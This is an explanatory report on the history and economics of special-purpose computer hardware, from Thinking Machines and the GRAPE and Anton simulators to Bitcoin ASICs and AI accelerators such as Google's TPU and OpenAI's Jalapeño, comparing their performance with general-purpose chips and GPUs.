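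*The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995) reports that a CM-1 cost $5 million, more than most AI laboratories could afford. Thinking Machines sold seven, mostly with subsidies arranged by DARPA, which had also given the company a $4.5 million contract to develop the machine. A research director, Howard Resnikov, had argued for a design that could solve a wider range of problems, but Hillis and the chief executive, Sheryl Handler, wanted a machine for AI research. Resnikov believed that this choice set the company back three years in the commercial market.

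The CM-2, announced in 1986, could run Fortran and had separate processors for floating-point arithmetic. According to Dave Waltz, who led the company's AI group, many early customers did most of their computing on the floating-point processors and ignored the 64,000 one-bit processors. Those customers were paying for an unusual architecture that they hardly used. They already knew how to program conventional supercomputers, but had to learn new methods to use the one-bit processors.

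Thinking Machines' sales still grew quickly. It made its first profit in 1989, $700,000 on revenue of $45 million, and in 1990 it led the market for parallel supercomputers with sales of about $65 million. Meanwhile, its rivals were developing cheaper parallel computers that connected a smaller number of powerful microprocessors, the same chips used in personal computers and workstations. These machines could run existing software, and their makers didn't have to pay for a new processor design.

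Hillis eventually accepted standard processors for the next model, the CM-5, but only after 18 months of internal argument. By October 1991, when Thinking Machines announced the CM-5 as its flagship, the company's original architecture had lost. The switch did not restore its lead. The chips it had chosen weren't ready, so some customers received machines with an older generation, and the CM-5 was at first slower than the CM-2. By then Intel and several smaller companies were shipping faster supercomputers. Competitors could also buy the same processors that Thinking Machines now used.

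### Why Thinking Machines went bankrupt

The company lost $17 million in 1992 and filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994. Taubes blames the company's managers, rejecting the common explanation that the end of the Cold War reduced government spending on science. Handler had turned down mergers and a public share offering when the company was most attractive to investors. She also signed a ten-year lease at $6 million a year, paying about $37 a square foot while a software company across the street paid $8. Sun and IBM later considered a partnership but were unwilling to take on the company's debts, which included $36 million in future rent.

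The timing of government spending partly supports Taubes. Around 1990, DARPA was preparing to lead a new supercomputing programme with a projected budget of several billion dollars through 1996, and it gave Thinking Machines an initial contract of $12 million. The government was still interested in fast computers, but the company lost its privileged position. In August 1991 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that DARPA had subsidised the sale of about 24 Connection Machines, sometimes paying the full price. The subsidies came to $55 million, a fifth of the company's total revenue up to then. After the government stopped favouring it, Thinking Machines had to win customers in an open market and began losing money.

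DARPA's support had also meant that Thinking Machines didn't have to build a machine that many people wanted. Lew Tucker, another research director, told Taubes, "Our charter was to build an interesting machine." In the early 1990s, analysts expected most growth in supercomputing to come from businesses searching their customer records for patterns. Thinking Machines had already sold two computers to American Express, but its leaders were reluctant to leave scientific work and spent a long time discussing whether to serve this market.

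Management and the lost subsidies therefore explain the bankruptcy better than competition from microprocessors alone. Fishman, who ran the company when it went bankrupt, thought it had still been three years ahead in parallel processing in 1989. Better managers might have used that lead to build the CM-5 sooner and find a larger partner. But they would probably still have had to give up the one-bit processors, because standard chips were cheaper and worked with existing programs. Thinking Machines survived as a small software company, selling programs for its former competitors' parallel computers.

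### Faster materials

Other engineers kept the usual organisation of a computer but tried to replace its silicon transistors with faster switches. For more than a decade, IBM worked on logic circuits made from Josephson junctions. A junction consists of two superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, separated by a very thin barrier. Current can cross the barrier without a voltage until it reaches a critical level, when the junction switches and a voltage appears. Switching takes a few trillionths of a second and uses very little energy, but the circuits had to operate in liquid helium at about 4 degrees above absolute zero.

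IBM ended its effort to build a Josephson computer in 1983 without bringing one to market. Its engineers had trouble making fast memory chips, and a redesign would have delayed the machine while silicon kept improving. IBM concluded that the remaining advantage over silicon would be too small to justify the cost. Military funding and weak management do not explain this case well, because IBM was one of the largest computer companies in the world and made the decision by comparing the project with its own silicon technology.

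Robert Keyes, a physicist at IBM, gave a deeper reason why replacements for the transistor kept failing. A computer sends signals through long chains of switches, and no two switches are exactly alike. Transistor circuits can tolerate these differences because they have gain, meaning a small change in the input produces a larger change in the output. Each circuit also draws on a power supply to bring its output back to a standard voltage for 0 or 1, so small errors disappear at each step instead of building up along the chain.

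Many proposed replacements had no comparable way to restore a signal. They switched only if the combined strength of their inputs passed a threshold. Suppose a device should switch when it receives two signals of strength 1 but not when it receives only one, so the threshold is set at 1.5. If signals and thresholds can each vary by 10 per cent, two weak signals still add up to 1.8, which is above the highest threshold of 1.65. If they can vary by 20 per cent, two weak signals add up to only 1.6, and a device with a threshold of 1.8 fails to switch. One carefully made device can work well in a laboratory, but a computer needs huge numbers of them to work together despite their differences. Josephson logic faced this problem as well as the expense of cooling.

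Keyes's objection applies less strongly to gallium arsenide, because engineers can make transistors with gain from it. Electrons move through it several times as easily as through silicon, which allows faster switching. But gallium arsenide has no natural insulator as good as the oxide that forms on silicon. That made it hard to build a counterpart to CMOS, and manufacturers could put far fewer gallium arsenide transistors on a chip.

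Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, chose gallium arsenide for the Cray-3. He aimed for a clock cycle of about 2 nanoseconds, about half that of his earlier Cray-2. A large version was expected to cost around $30 million. The project ran years late, partly because the circuits had to fit into very small modules that were hard to assemble. In 1991 its only customer, a government computing centre at Livermore in California, cancelled its order and chose the C90, a silicon machine from Cray's former company. Cray's new company placed one Cray-3 at an American atmospheric research centre in 1993 but never sold one, and went bankrupt in March 1995.

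This defeat showed how hard it was for a small company to develop a new material while silicon manufacturers improved a technology that already had a vast market. It was not a direct victory for desktop chips, because the C90 did not use ordinary microprocessors. The end of the Cold War left fewer buyers for expensive supercomputers, which probably hurt the company too, but the Livermore centre still had the money for one in 1991 and bought a silicon machine.

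## Which special-purpose machines won, and for how long?

In 1989, astronomers at the University of Tokyo finished a small computer that could only calculate the gravitational pull between stars. It did this about as fast as a Cray X-MP supercomputer and cost a ten-thousandth as much, according to *Hierarchical N-body simulations with auto-tuning for heterogeneous systems* (2011). Its successors led their field for more than a decade. Special-purpose machines for simulating molecules and mining Bitcoin have stayed ahead for even longer.

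### A pipeline for gravity

To simulate a star cluster, a computer adds up the pull of every star on every other, moves the stars a little, and repeats. The acceleration of star i is

aᵢ = Σⱼ G mⱼ rᵢⱼ / (rᵢⱼ² + ε²)^(3/2)

where mⱼ is the mass of star j, rᵢⱼ is its position relative to star i, and G is the gravitational constant. The small length ε stops the force from becoming infinite when two stars almost collide. If all the stars in a cluster of 10,000 move at once, each step needs about 100 million of these terms.

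The Tokyo machines, called GRAPE (short for "gravity pipe"), had separate arithmetic units for each operation in the formula. The first units subtracted positions, the next squared the differences, and so on until the last added the result to a running total. As one pair of stars moved to the second stage, another pair entered the first, so a full pipeline could finish one pair every clock cycle. An ordinary workstation did everything else. It had to send only 10,000 positions to get 100 million calculations done, so the link between the two machines could be fairly slow.

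GRAPE's advantage came from using a larger share of its transistors for arithmetic, according to *Current Status of GRAPE Project* by Jun Makino (2008), one of GRAPE's designers. A microprocessor of the mid-2000s had about a billion transistors but only eight floating-point units of roughly 100,000 transistors each, so about 99.9 per cent of its transistors did something other than arithmetic. The GRAPE-6 chip had only 10 million transistors but around 400 arithmetic units, each built for its own step of the formula.

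GRAPE-4 reached a peak of 1.08 trillion operations per second in 1995, and GRAPE-6 reached 64 trillion in 2002. Makino (2009), in *GRAPE-DR and Next-Generation GRAPE*, says the machines had been faster than general-purpose computers since 1995, at about a hundredth of the development cost. Those are peak speeds on one task, and the practical gain over standard software was about a hundredfold, according to *A pilgrimage to gravity on GPUs* (2012). Makino, Fukushige and colleagues (2003), in *GRAPE-6*, expected the gap in price-performance to grow and predicted that their next machine would do more than 1,000 times as much work per dollar as a general-purpose computer.

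### Why the GRAPE line stopped

They never built that machine as planned, because designing a custom chip and preparing it for production had become too expensive. The table uses Makino's figures. The last two budgets are based on his rule that a project needs at least three times the chip's start-up cost, because a smaller budget leaves too little money to buy chips in quantity.

| Year | Chip | Start-up cost | Total budget |
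|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | GRAPE-4 | $0.2 million | $2.5 million |
| 1997 | GRAPE-6 | $1.5 million | $5 million |
| 2004 | New design | At least $5 million | $15 million needed |
| 2008 | New design | Nearly $10 million | $30 million needed |

The start-up cost rose about 50-fold in 16 years, or 28 per cent a year. Makino thought $15 million was far too much for a computer that served a narrow part of astrophysics. He also rejected a large international project, because it would take too long. A telescope that opens late can still make observations no other telescope can, but a special-purpose computer is worthless if ordinary computers have overtaken it by the time it is ready. As a rule of thumb, he thought a special-purpose computer project should begin with a 100-fold advantage in price-performance, with a factor of 10 to cover five years of development and another 10 to cover five years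 of use.

The team instead designed GRAPE-DR, a chip with 512 small programmable processors that could serve other sciences too. Makino says the team widened its range "primarily to get funded". The first samples arrived in 2006, when GPUs were becoming programmable enough for scientific work. GRAPE-DR had a peak speed of 512 billion operations per second, compared with 518 billion for Nvidia's GeForce 8800, which the same manufacturer made on the same 90-nanometre process. GRAPE-DR used 450 million transistors and the GeForce used 681 million, so GRAPE-DR did only 1.5 times as much per transistor. It also cost more per unit of silicon, because few people bought it. A new version took about five years to develop, compared with one year for a GPU.

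More money would probably not have saved the original design. In 2003, Makino and colleagues had sketched a fixed-pipeline chip for the same 90-nanometre process. It would have reached about 600 billion operations per second, only slightly more than the GeForce. It would have used much less power, an estimated 20 watts, and real programs seldom came close to a GPU's peak. But the designers had expected a thousandfold advantage over microprocessors, and by then the main competitor was the GPU.

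GRAPE's clear lead therefore lasted from 1995 until about 2007. Makino later returned to gravity chips, and *GRAPE-8* (Makino and Daisaka, 2012) reported 20.5 billion operations per second per watt for a card with two of the new chips. Including the host computer and using effective rather than peak speed reduced this to about 5 billion, still more than twice the best figure on the Green500 list of energy-efficient supercomputers.

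### Anton and the movement of molecules

Molecular dynamics works much like a simulation of stars, with electric charges and chemical bonds in place of gravity. Each step covers a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), but the changes that biologists want to see in a protein can take milliseconds, which means hundreds of billions of steps. More processors allow simulations of larger molecules, but they help less with longer periods, because no step can begin until the previous one has finished.

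David Shaw, a hedge-fund founder and former computer science professor, financed a machine that would compute each simulation step faster. The first Anton, with 512 custom chips, began operating in October 2008. *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* (Shaw, Dror and colleagues, 2009) reports that it could simulate more than 15 microseconds a day, roughly 100 times as much as was typical for the best software on the fastest general-purpose machines. The paper also describes a 1,031-microsecond simulation of one protein, when the longest published simulation of that kind had covered 10 microseconds.

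Each Anton chip had 32 fixed pipelines that calculated the forces between nearby atoms. On an ordinary processor, calculating these forces took 64 per cent of the time. Even infinitely fast pipelines would have made the whole simulation only 2.8 times as fast, because the other 36 per cent would not have sped up. Shaw and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm to give the pipelines more of the work, calculating the forces between more pairs of atoms directly and using a coarser approximation for distant ones. This change raised the time per step from 88 to 185 milliseconds on an ordinary processor but cut it from 39 to 15 microseconds on Anton.

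Steps that short leave little time for communication. Anton's chips could exchange messages in tens of nanoseconds, while ordinary computer clusters took microseconds. A single step typically involved thousands of messages per chip.

D. E. Shaw Research has built two more generations, which Adams, Batson and colleagues (2021), in *The Anton 3 ASIC*, compare with the first.

| | Anton 1 | Anton 2 | Anton 3 |
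|---|---|---|---|
| Design completed | 2007 | 2012 | 2020 |
| Process (nanometres) | 90 | 40 | 7 |
| Transistors (billions) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 31.8 |
| Clock rate (gigahertz) | 0.485; pipelines 0.97 | 1.65 | 2.8 |
| Power per chip (watts) | 30 | 190 | 360 |

*Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) reports that the Anton 3 machine is about ten times as fast as Anton 2 and more than 100 times as fast as any other supercomputer then available. The ratio varies with the size of the simulation. *From Byte to Bench to Bedside* (2023) gives a 460-fold advantage over general-purpose supercomputers for a system of 2.2 million atoms.

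Anton 3's lead is smaller when single chips are compared. Adam Butts, who led its physical design, said one Anton 3 chip was about 20 times as fast as Nvidia's A100, according to the trade publication The Next Platform. The lead is probably larger with many chips because GPUs lose time communicating when they work on one simulation together, and Anton's fast links between chips then become an advantage.

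Anton still has a large lead over whole supercomputers. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center has run a 64-chip Anton 3 since April 2025, and PSC's *National Anton Resource for Biomolecular Simulation* describes Anton as roughly 100 times as fast as general-purpose machines. But the chip-for-chip lead has probably shrunk. If GPUs have become 36 per cent faster each year since the A100 came out in 2020, as Rahman's long-run trend for AI arithmetic implies, a 20-fold lead would be about threefold by 2026. Molecular simulations need more precise numbers than AI does, so they may have gained less from newer GPUs. Ordinary supercomputers also benefit from better mathematics. Many researchers have reason to speed up these simulations, which take up more than 20 per cent of the workload on the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, according to the Simons Foundation's *Mathematicians Unleash Multifold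 Speed Boost for Supercomputer Simulations of Molecules* (2026).

D. E. Shaw Research has never had to earn back Anton's costs in a market. It doesn't sell the machines, and it lends the one in Pittsburgh free for non-commercial research. A project that depended on research grants, as GRAPE did, would have struggled to pay for a 7-nanometre chip.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners have to make a profit. They compete to find a number that, when combined with recent transactions and put through a fixed calculation called SHA-256, gives a result below a target. They search by trial and error, and each attempt is independent and needs very little data. When miners as a group become faster, the Bitcoin network makes the target harder to hit, so a miner who keeps old hardware earns less for the same electricity.

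Miners first used CPUs, then GPUs, which could try many numbers at once. They then moved to FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits the user can rewire after manufacture. An FPGA can perform SHA-256 directly in its circuits, without fetching instructions, but making it rewirable takes a lot of silicon. Makino estimates that a basic logic element on an FPGA takes at least a few hundred transistors, while a gate on a custom chip takes about ten. ASICs, custom chips designed only for mining, didn't need this extra silicon and quickly replaced FPGAs.

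*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) measured how many Bitcoin-mining attempts per second each chip made per square millimetre of silicon. The best ASIC made about 600,000 times as many as the baseline, an AMD Athlon 64 CPU. Performance varied by a factor of almost 600 among the ASICs, so the moves from CPU to GPU to FPGA to the first ASICs together improved performance about 1,000-fold. CPUs and GPUs have never regained the lead in Bitcoin mining, although each generation of ASICs soon had to compete with a better one.

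### Separating the design from the transistors

Mining ASICs improved extremely fast after they first appeared, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff wanted to know how much of this was due to better designs. They divided each chip's improvement by the part that better transistors could explain:

specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain from transistors

If a new chip is 12 times as fast as an old one, and its transistors alone should have made it 8 times as fast, the specialisation return has risen by a factor of 1.5. That return includes everything that improves a chip without a larger physical budget, such as a better circuit layout, compiler or algorithm.

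To estimate the gain from transistors, Fuchs and Wentzlaff used data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. They worked out how many transistors fit on a chip of a given area and process, how fast those transistors switch, and how many can be active before the chip exceeds its power limit. The power limit greatly reduces the gain for large chips. By their estimate, an 800-square-millimetre chip on a 5-nanometre process could do about 1,000 times as much as a small 45-nanometre chip, but only about 300 times as much if limited to 800 watts.

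Among mining ASICs introduced between late 2012 and 2016, performance per unit of area rose 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, while the specialisation return rose only 1.7-fold. Transistors contributed so much because the first mining chips were made with old, cheap processes. Within 15 months, designers moved from a 110-nanometre process to a 28-nanometre one, far faster than Moore's law, because they were catching up with the rest of the chip industry, which they could do only once.

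Fuchs and Wentzlaff found a similar pattern in two other mature fields. Across 12 video-decoding chips published from 2006 to 2017, speed rose up to 64-fold and energy efficiency up to 34-fold. The fastest chip had about 36 times as many transistors as the slowest, and the best performers had a lower specialisation return than the first chip. In tests on 24 computer games, GPUs improved 13- to 16-fold between the 65-nanometre and 16-nanometre generations, while their average specialisation return ended up 1.0 to 1.6 times as high.

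Neural networks were different because researchers were still finding better ways to run them. The evidence came from two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, on FPGAs made with 28- and 20-nanometre processes. Speed rose about 24-fold on AlexNet and 9-fold on VGG-16, and the specialisation return rose as much as sixfold. Part of the gain came from algorithms that needed fewer multiplications. Even here, the fastest designs led because they used more of the chip, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the return to level off as the field matured.

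Keeping 36 times as many transistors busy takes skill, but the formula attributes the whole gain to the transistors. The specialisation return can therefore stay flat even when designers do good work. A flat return does show how much they depended on getting more transistors.

### One large step

GRAPE and Anton fit the same pattern. A GRAPE-6 chip was about 50 times as fast as a GRAPE-4 chip, and its manufacturing process was 0.25 micrometres rather than 1. Under Dennard scaling, that change would provide 16 times as many transistors running 4 times as fast, or 64 times the switching, so better transistors could explain the whole gain.

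Butts said that a single Anton 3 chip was faster than the entire 512-chip Anton 1 on most sizes of simulation it could handle, which implies a gain per chip of more than 500-fold. An Anton 3 chip has 159 times as many transistors as an Anton 1 chip, and its clock is 2.9 to 5.8 times as fast, depending on which of Anton 1's two clock rates is used. Together, these would give a 460- to 920-fold gain. This estimate is much cruder than Fuchs and Wentzlaff's model, and the comparison favours the newer chip because it does not have to communicate with 511 others. Still, it suggests that a large rise in specialisation return after the first Anton is unlikely.

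Specialising gave one large gain in all three cases, roughly 100-fold for GRAPE and Anton and 1,000-fold for Bitcoin. After that, the chips improved mainly through transistor progress that was also available to their rivals. Anton's lead over supercomputers was about 100-fold in both 2009 and 2021 because its designers adopted newer manufacturing processes. In the eight years between Anton 2 and Anton 3, GPUs on Rahman's trend would have become about 12 times as fast, roughly matching Anton's own gain. If Shaw had stopped paying for new chips in 2012, most of the lead would have disappeared.

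### GPUs since 2019

The GPU record since Fuchs and Wentzlaff's paper supports this only in part. They projected that neural-network performance on FPGAs would rise just another 2.1- to 3.4-fold before transistors stopped improving, which they expected at 5 nanometres. Manufacturers have since gone well beyond that point. GPUs are a different kind of chip, but they gained about as much in a single generation, with Nvidia's H100 reaching 3.2 times the A100's peak inference speed.

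Much of this progress came from further specialisation. In Dally's breakdown of GPU gains, shorter number formats and matrix instructions accounted for about 70 per cent of the improvement between 2012 and 2024. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method would attribute more of the gain to transistors, because the extra arithmetic units required more of them, but it would still show a substantial return from specialisation. AI chips could keep specialising because the task changed as researchers learned to make networks work with shorter numbers. Bitcoin mining chips couldn't reduce precision in the same way, because a single wrong bit makes a SHA-256 result useless.

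With number formats held fixed, the result is more like the other cases, because Rahman's 36 per cent a year is slightly less than the 41 per cent that corresponds to a doubling of transistors every two years. So a task that is still changing can provide several large gains instead of one, but each can happen only once.

### What the winners had in common

Gravity simulations, molecular dynamics and Bitcoin mining each have a core calculation that stays the same for years. All three divide into a huge number of similar pieces, and the chips do a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data they receive. Molecular dynamics fits this pattern least well, which is why Anton needed its own network. Each machine also had buyers willing to pay for speed. Miners lost money if they fell behind, and Shaw wanted simulations that nobody else could run. GRAPE lost its buyers when the cost of a chip outgrew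 astronomers' grants. The Connection Machine had plenty of parallel processors, but many of its customers needed a wider range of programs than those processors could run well.

Some of these conditions also limit later progress. In an article for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff call this a paradox. They argue that a stable, well-understood and highly parallel task is ideal for a special-purpose chip, but that these same qualities mean designers soon run out of ways to improve the chip.

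A fixed design can also keep a machine from using better algorithms. For a million stars, Makino and colleagues estimated that methods which approximate the pull of distant groups, or update it less often, could reduce the computation about 50-fold. GRAPE-6 could not easily use these methods to the full because its memory system read particles only in a fixed order. Its hardware advantage outweighed this loss, but a machine with only a tenfold advantage would have been slower than an ordinary computer running the better method.

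The right conditions do not guarantee success either. MDGRAPE-4, a chip from the Japanese research institute Riken, resembled Anton's chip and served the same field, but *On the Feasibility of FPGA Acceleration of Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2018) describes it as less successful.

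## How have AI-specific chips fared against GPUs since 2015?

Neural networks suit special-purpose chips well because most of their computation is multiplying grids of numbers, which splits into many similar pieces, and because a few companies need enormous amounts of it. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) started with roughly a 15-fold lead over the GPU it competed with. Nvidia soon put similar circuits into its own GPUs, and few of the independent companies that followed Google have sold many chips.

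### Google's first TPU

Google began discussing special hardware for its data centres in 2006 but decided against it, because the few programs that would have benefited could run on spare computers at no extra cost (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). In 2013 the company projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres. It set its engineers a target of ten times the cost-performance of GPUs at inference, and they had a chip running in its data centres 15 months after starting the design.

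The main part of the chip is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. The array reads each input once and uses it many times, which saves the energy of repeated memory reads. Each cell stores one weight, while inputs move left to right and running totals move top to bottom.

Take a grid of four cells, with weights 2 and 4 in the top row and 1 and 6 in the bottom row. The inputs 3 and 5 produce two outputs in three clock cycles:

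1. The 3 enters the top-left cell, which multiplies it by 2 and sends the result, 6, down.
2. The 5 enters the bottom-left cell, which multiplies it by 1 and adds the 6. The first output is 11. Meanwhile the 3 has moved to the top-right cell, which multiplies it by 4 and sends 12 down.
3. The 5 moves to the bottom-right cell, which multiplies it by 6 and adds the 12. The second output is 42.

The next pair of inputs follows one cycle behind, so every cell is busy once the grid is full. The TPU's grid had 256 rows and 256 columns, or 65,536 cells. Each cell could do two operations per cycle, and the chip ran at 700 million cycles a second, so its peak speed was 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Control circuits took up only 2 per cent of the chip.

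Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU, both of which Google was using at the time. They ran six programs that represented 95 per cent of Google's neural-network inference. On average, weighted by how much Google used each program, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. It was only as fast as the GPU on one program, but 60 times as fast on another.

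The TPU did 41 to 83 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 25 to 29 times as much as the GPU, excluding the power used by the server that each accelerator needs. With the server included, it did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU.

Some of the TPU's lead came from Google's need for fast responses. One program had to answer waiting users within 7 milliseconds, and under that limit the GPU reached only 37 per cent of its maximum throughput, while the TPU reached 80 per cent. The comparison also favoured the TPU because the CPU did its arithmetic on longer numbers. If 8-bit arithmetic had sped up every CPU program as much as it sped up the one Google tested, the TPU's advantage per watt over the CPU would have fallen to 12- to 24-fold. However, slow memory limited the TPU to an average of 21 trillion operations per second, and Jouppi and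 colleagues calculated that the K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled its speed.

Google was the TPU's only customer, which removed several of the obstacles that Lisp machine makers had faced. Google knew which programs the chip had to run and how many chips it would need. Its developers had written those programs in its own TensorFlow software, usually in 1,500 lines or fewer, so they could move them to the new chip without rewriting them. Earlier neural-network chips had needed more than a large technical lead to succeed. In 1995 a research group deployed only 25 workstations with a custom chip, although they ran neural networks 25 times as fast as an ordinary Sun workstation.

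### Nvidia adopts the main idea

Nvidia had not designed the K80 for inference, and its chips improved quickly once it began designing for that purpose. Its P40 could perform 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 250 watts. Based on rated power, the TPU's peak operations per watt were about 66 times the K80's but only 6.5 times the P40's. Much of the P40's gain over the K80 came from moving to 8-bit numbers, which the TPU already used, and from a newer manufacturing process. Jouppi and colleagues objected that the P40 did not exist when Google deployed the TPU, and that Google could have improved its chip too.

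The larger change came in 2017 with Nvidia's V100, which had 640 tensor cores. Each of these circuits multiplies two four-by-four grids of numbers and adds the result to a third grid in a single cycle. That takes 64 multiply-adds, or 128 operations, so at 1.53 billion cycles per second the 640 cores could perform 125 trillion operations per second, compared with about 16 trillion for the V100's ordinary 32-bit units. Tensor cores, which carry out Nvidia's matrix instructions, are much smaller than the TPU's array but save energy in a similar way.

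Nvidia may not have been copying Google. Google revealed the TPU in May 2016, only a year before Nvidia announced the V100, and a new GPU usually takes longer than that to design. Researchers had also described systolic arrays by 1980, so anyone could use the idea. With the V100, buyers could get fast matrix arithmetic from a GPU and keep using existing software for everything else.

Google kept improving the TPU, and from 2017 its new versions could both train and run models. But its lead over GPUs became much smaller. In 2023 Google reported that its fourth-generation TPU was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 in systems of similar size. That was enough for Google, but a chip with so small a lead would have been hard to sell to customers who already had GPU software.

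### Five companies that challenged the GPU

Investors and chip makers put billions of dollars into AI chips other than GPUs. The prices paid for Nervana and Graphcore, and the value of Nvidia's deal with Groq, come from press reports.

| Company | Money | Performance claimed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervana | Intel bought it in 2016 for about $400 million | Training up to 100 times as fast as on GPUs within three years | Intel dropped its chips in early 2020 |
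| Habana | Intel bought it in 2019 for about $2 billion | Up to 4 times the throughput of the same number of GPUs | Missed a $500 million sales target for 2024 |
| Graphcore | Raised about $700 million | Up to 100 times as fast as the best systems of 2016 | SoftBank bought it in 2024 for about $600 million |
| Groq | Raised $750 million in 2025, at a value of $6.9 billion | A quadrillion operations per second on one chip | $20 billion deal with Nvidia in December 2025 |
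| Cerebras | Raised $1.1 billion in 2025, at a value of $8.1 billion | Inference 20 times as fast as GPU cloud services | Supplies OpenAI |

Graphcore and Habana both submitted results to the MLPerf training tests. In late 2021, a Graphcore system with 16 chips trained an image-recognition network in about 28 minutes, and an Nvidia system with eight A100s took about 29. Each Graphcore chip was therefore about half as fast as an A100. Graphcore preferred to compare systems by price, which made its result look better, but even on that basis it was far from 100 times as fast. Its revenue in 2022 was only $2.7 million.

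Habana came closer with its second chip, Gaudi2, which in 2022 took 36 per cent less time than the A100 to train the same kind of network. But the A100 was already two years old, and Nvidia began shipping the H100 later that year. On a 2023 test based on GPT-3, 384 Gaudi2 chips took 312 minutes and 3,584 H100s took 11, so each H100 did about three times as much work per minute. Five months later, software that let Gaudi2 use 8-bit numbers cut its time to 154 minutes and narrowed the H100's lead per chip to about 1.5 times. By then most buyers had software and staff for Nvidia's chips, and a slower alternative had to be much cheaper to interest them.

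Groq and Cerebras had more success by targeting a task that GPUs did poorly, which was answering single users quickly. In that task, slow memory leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic units idle. Groq, whose founder Jonathan Ross had worked on the TPU, kept all the weights in fast on-chip memory. Each chip held only about 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion one-byte weights needed more than 300 chips. Cerebras made one processor out of an entire silicon wafer, about 56 times the area of Nvidia's V100. Its third version has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Both designs produced tokens for each user much faster than GPUs did, but not necessarily more tokens per dollar. Cerebras long declined to take part in the MLPerf benchmarks, which makes its broader claims harder to check.

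Groq and Cerebras then each became closely tied to a much larger company. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) calls Nvidia's December 2025 deal with Groq an acquisition, though formally Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross and other staff. According to a white paper by Tensordyne, a rival chip company, Nvidia now combines racks of Groq chips with racks of its own Rubin GPUs to serve large models at high speed. As it did with matrix units, Nvidia has added a rival's strength to its own products. Cerebras got 83 per cent of its 2023 revenue from G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and in January 2026 signed a contract with OpenAI worth more than $10 billion.

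Chips from start-ups are also rare in research. Air Street Press counted 15,327 citations of Nvidia's A100 in research papers and 264 of Groq's chips, the most for any start-up. Many of those papers come from universities with older equipment, so the count is weak evidence about large data centres. Nvidia's main competition there comes from its own customers.

### Why large buyers can succeed with a smaller lead

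Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia chips provided just over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that chips designed by Google and Amazon provided most of the rest. It also found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. These figures compare chips by peak 8-bit speed, so they are only a rough guide to how much useful work each company can do.

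Google and Amazon can use chips that would fail on the open market because they avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, while Nvidia's chief executive said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Suppose a company designs its own chip with the same production cost, and the partner that arranges manufacturing charges double that, or $12,800. The chip then needs only 32 to 43 per cent of the B200's performance to match its performance per dollar of purchase price. The threshold rises once running costs are included, because slower chips need more electricity and data-centre space for the same work, but the company can still save money with a chip slower than the B200.

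A company that designs its own chip must use many of them to recover the design cost. If the design costs $500 million and each chip replaces a $30,000 B200, the company saves $17,200 per chip and recovers the cost after about 29,000 chips. Nvidia had shipped about three million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, so the largest buyers can easily use 29,000 chips. A start-up has the same design costs but no guaranteed orders, and it needs a profit margin. Its customers must also pay to adapt their software, so they will want a large improvement over GPUs.

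The pool of possible customers is also shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All except Oracle have their own chip programmes. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it wants to design chips too, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

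Large buyers can also fail at making their own chips. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer than OpenAI without building a successful programme. Both companies have the money and the demand, so the cause is probably weak designs or software. Guaranteed orders let a company try again after a poor chip, which Graphcore could not afford to do for long.

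Google's TPUs have succeeded internally, and the company's own demand has paid for a decade of development. Google is now testing whether they can win outside customers in competition with Nvidia. It has rented TPUs through its cloud service for years, and Anthropic is among the users. In the second quarter of 2026, it delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centres for the first time, according to remarks by Alphabet's finance chief quoted by the investor Tunguz. Alphabet expects most of the revenue from these sales in 2027.

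### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, for its own use, as Google did with the first TPU. Like the TPU, it has a systolic array as its matrix unit. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom to run language models. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reports that the company has not ruled out offering it more widely later. The chip is not meant for training, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and other suppliers.

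OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026) compared the company's chip with Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three open-weight models. The table gives the ratio of Jalapeño's peak throughput to Nvidia's. The last column is calculated from the chips' power ratings of 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300.

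| Model | Nvidia chip | Throughput per watt | Throughput per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9× | 1.1× |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7× | 0.8× |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5× | 0.8× |

Jalapeño does about as much work as a Blackwell GPU, or slightly less, but uses much less power. OpenAI cares most about power because it can get chips more easily than electricity. Jalapeño's advantage is larger when each user needs fast replies. At 169 tokens per second per user, the highest speed the GB300 reached on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño delivered 104 times the GB300's throughput per watt. This ratio, like Nvidia's own comparisons at high speeds, exaggerates the difference under ordinary conditions.

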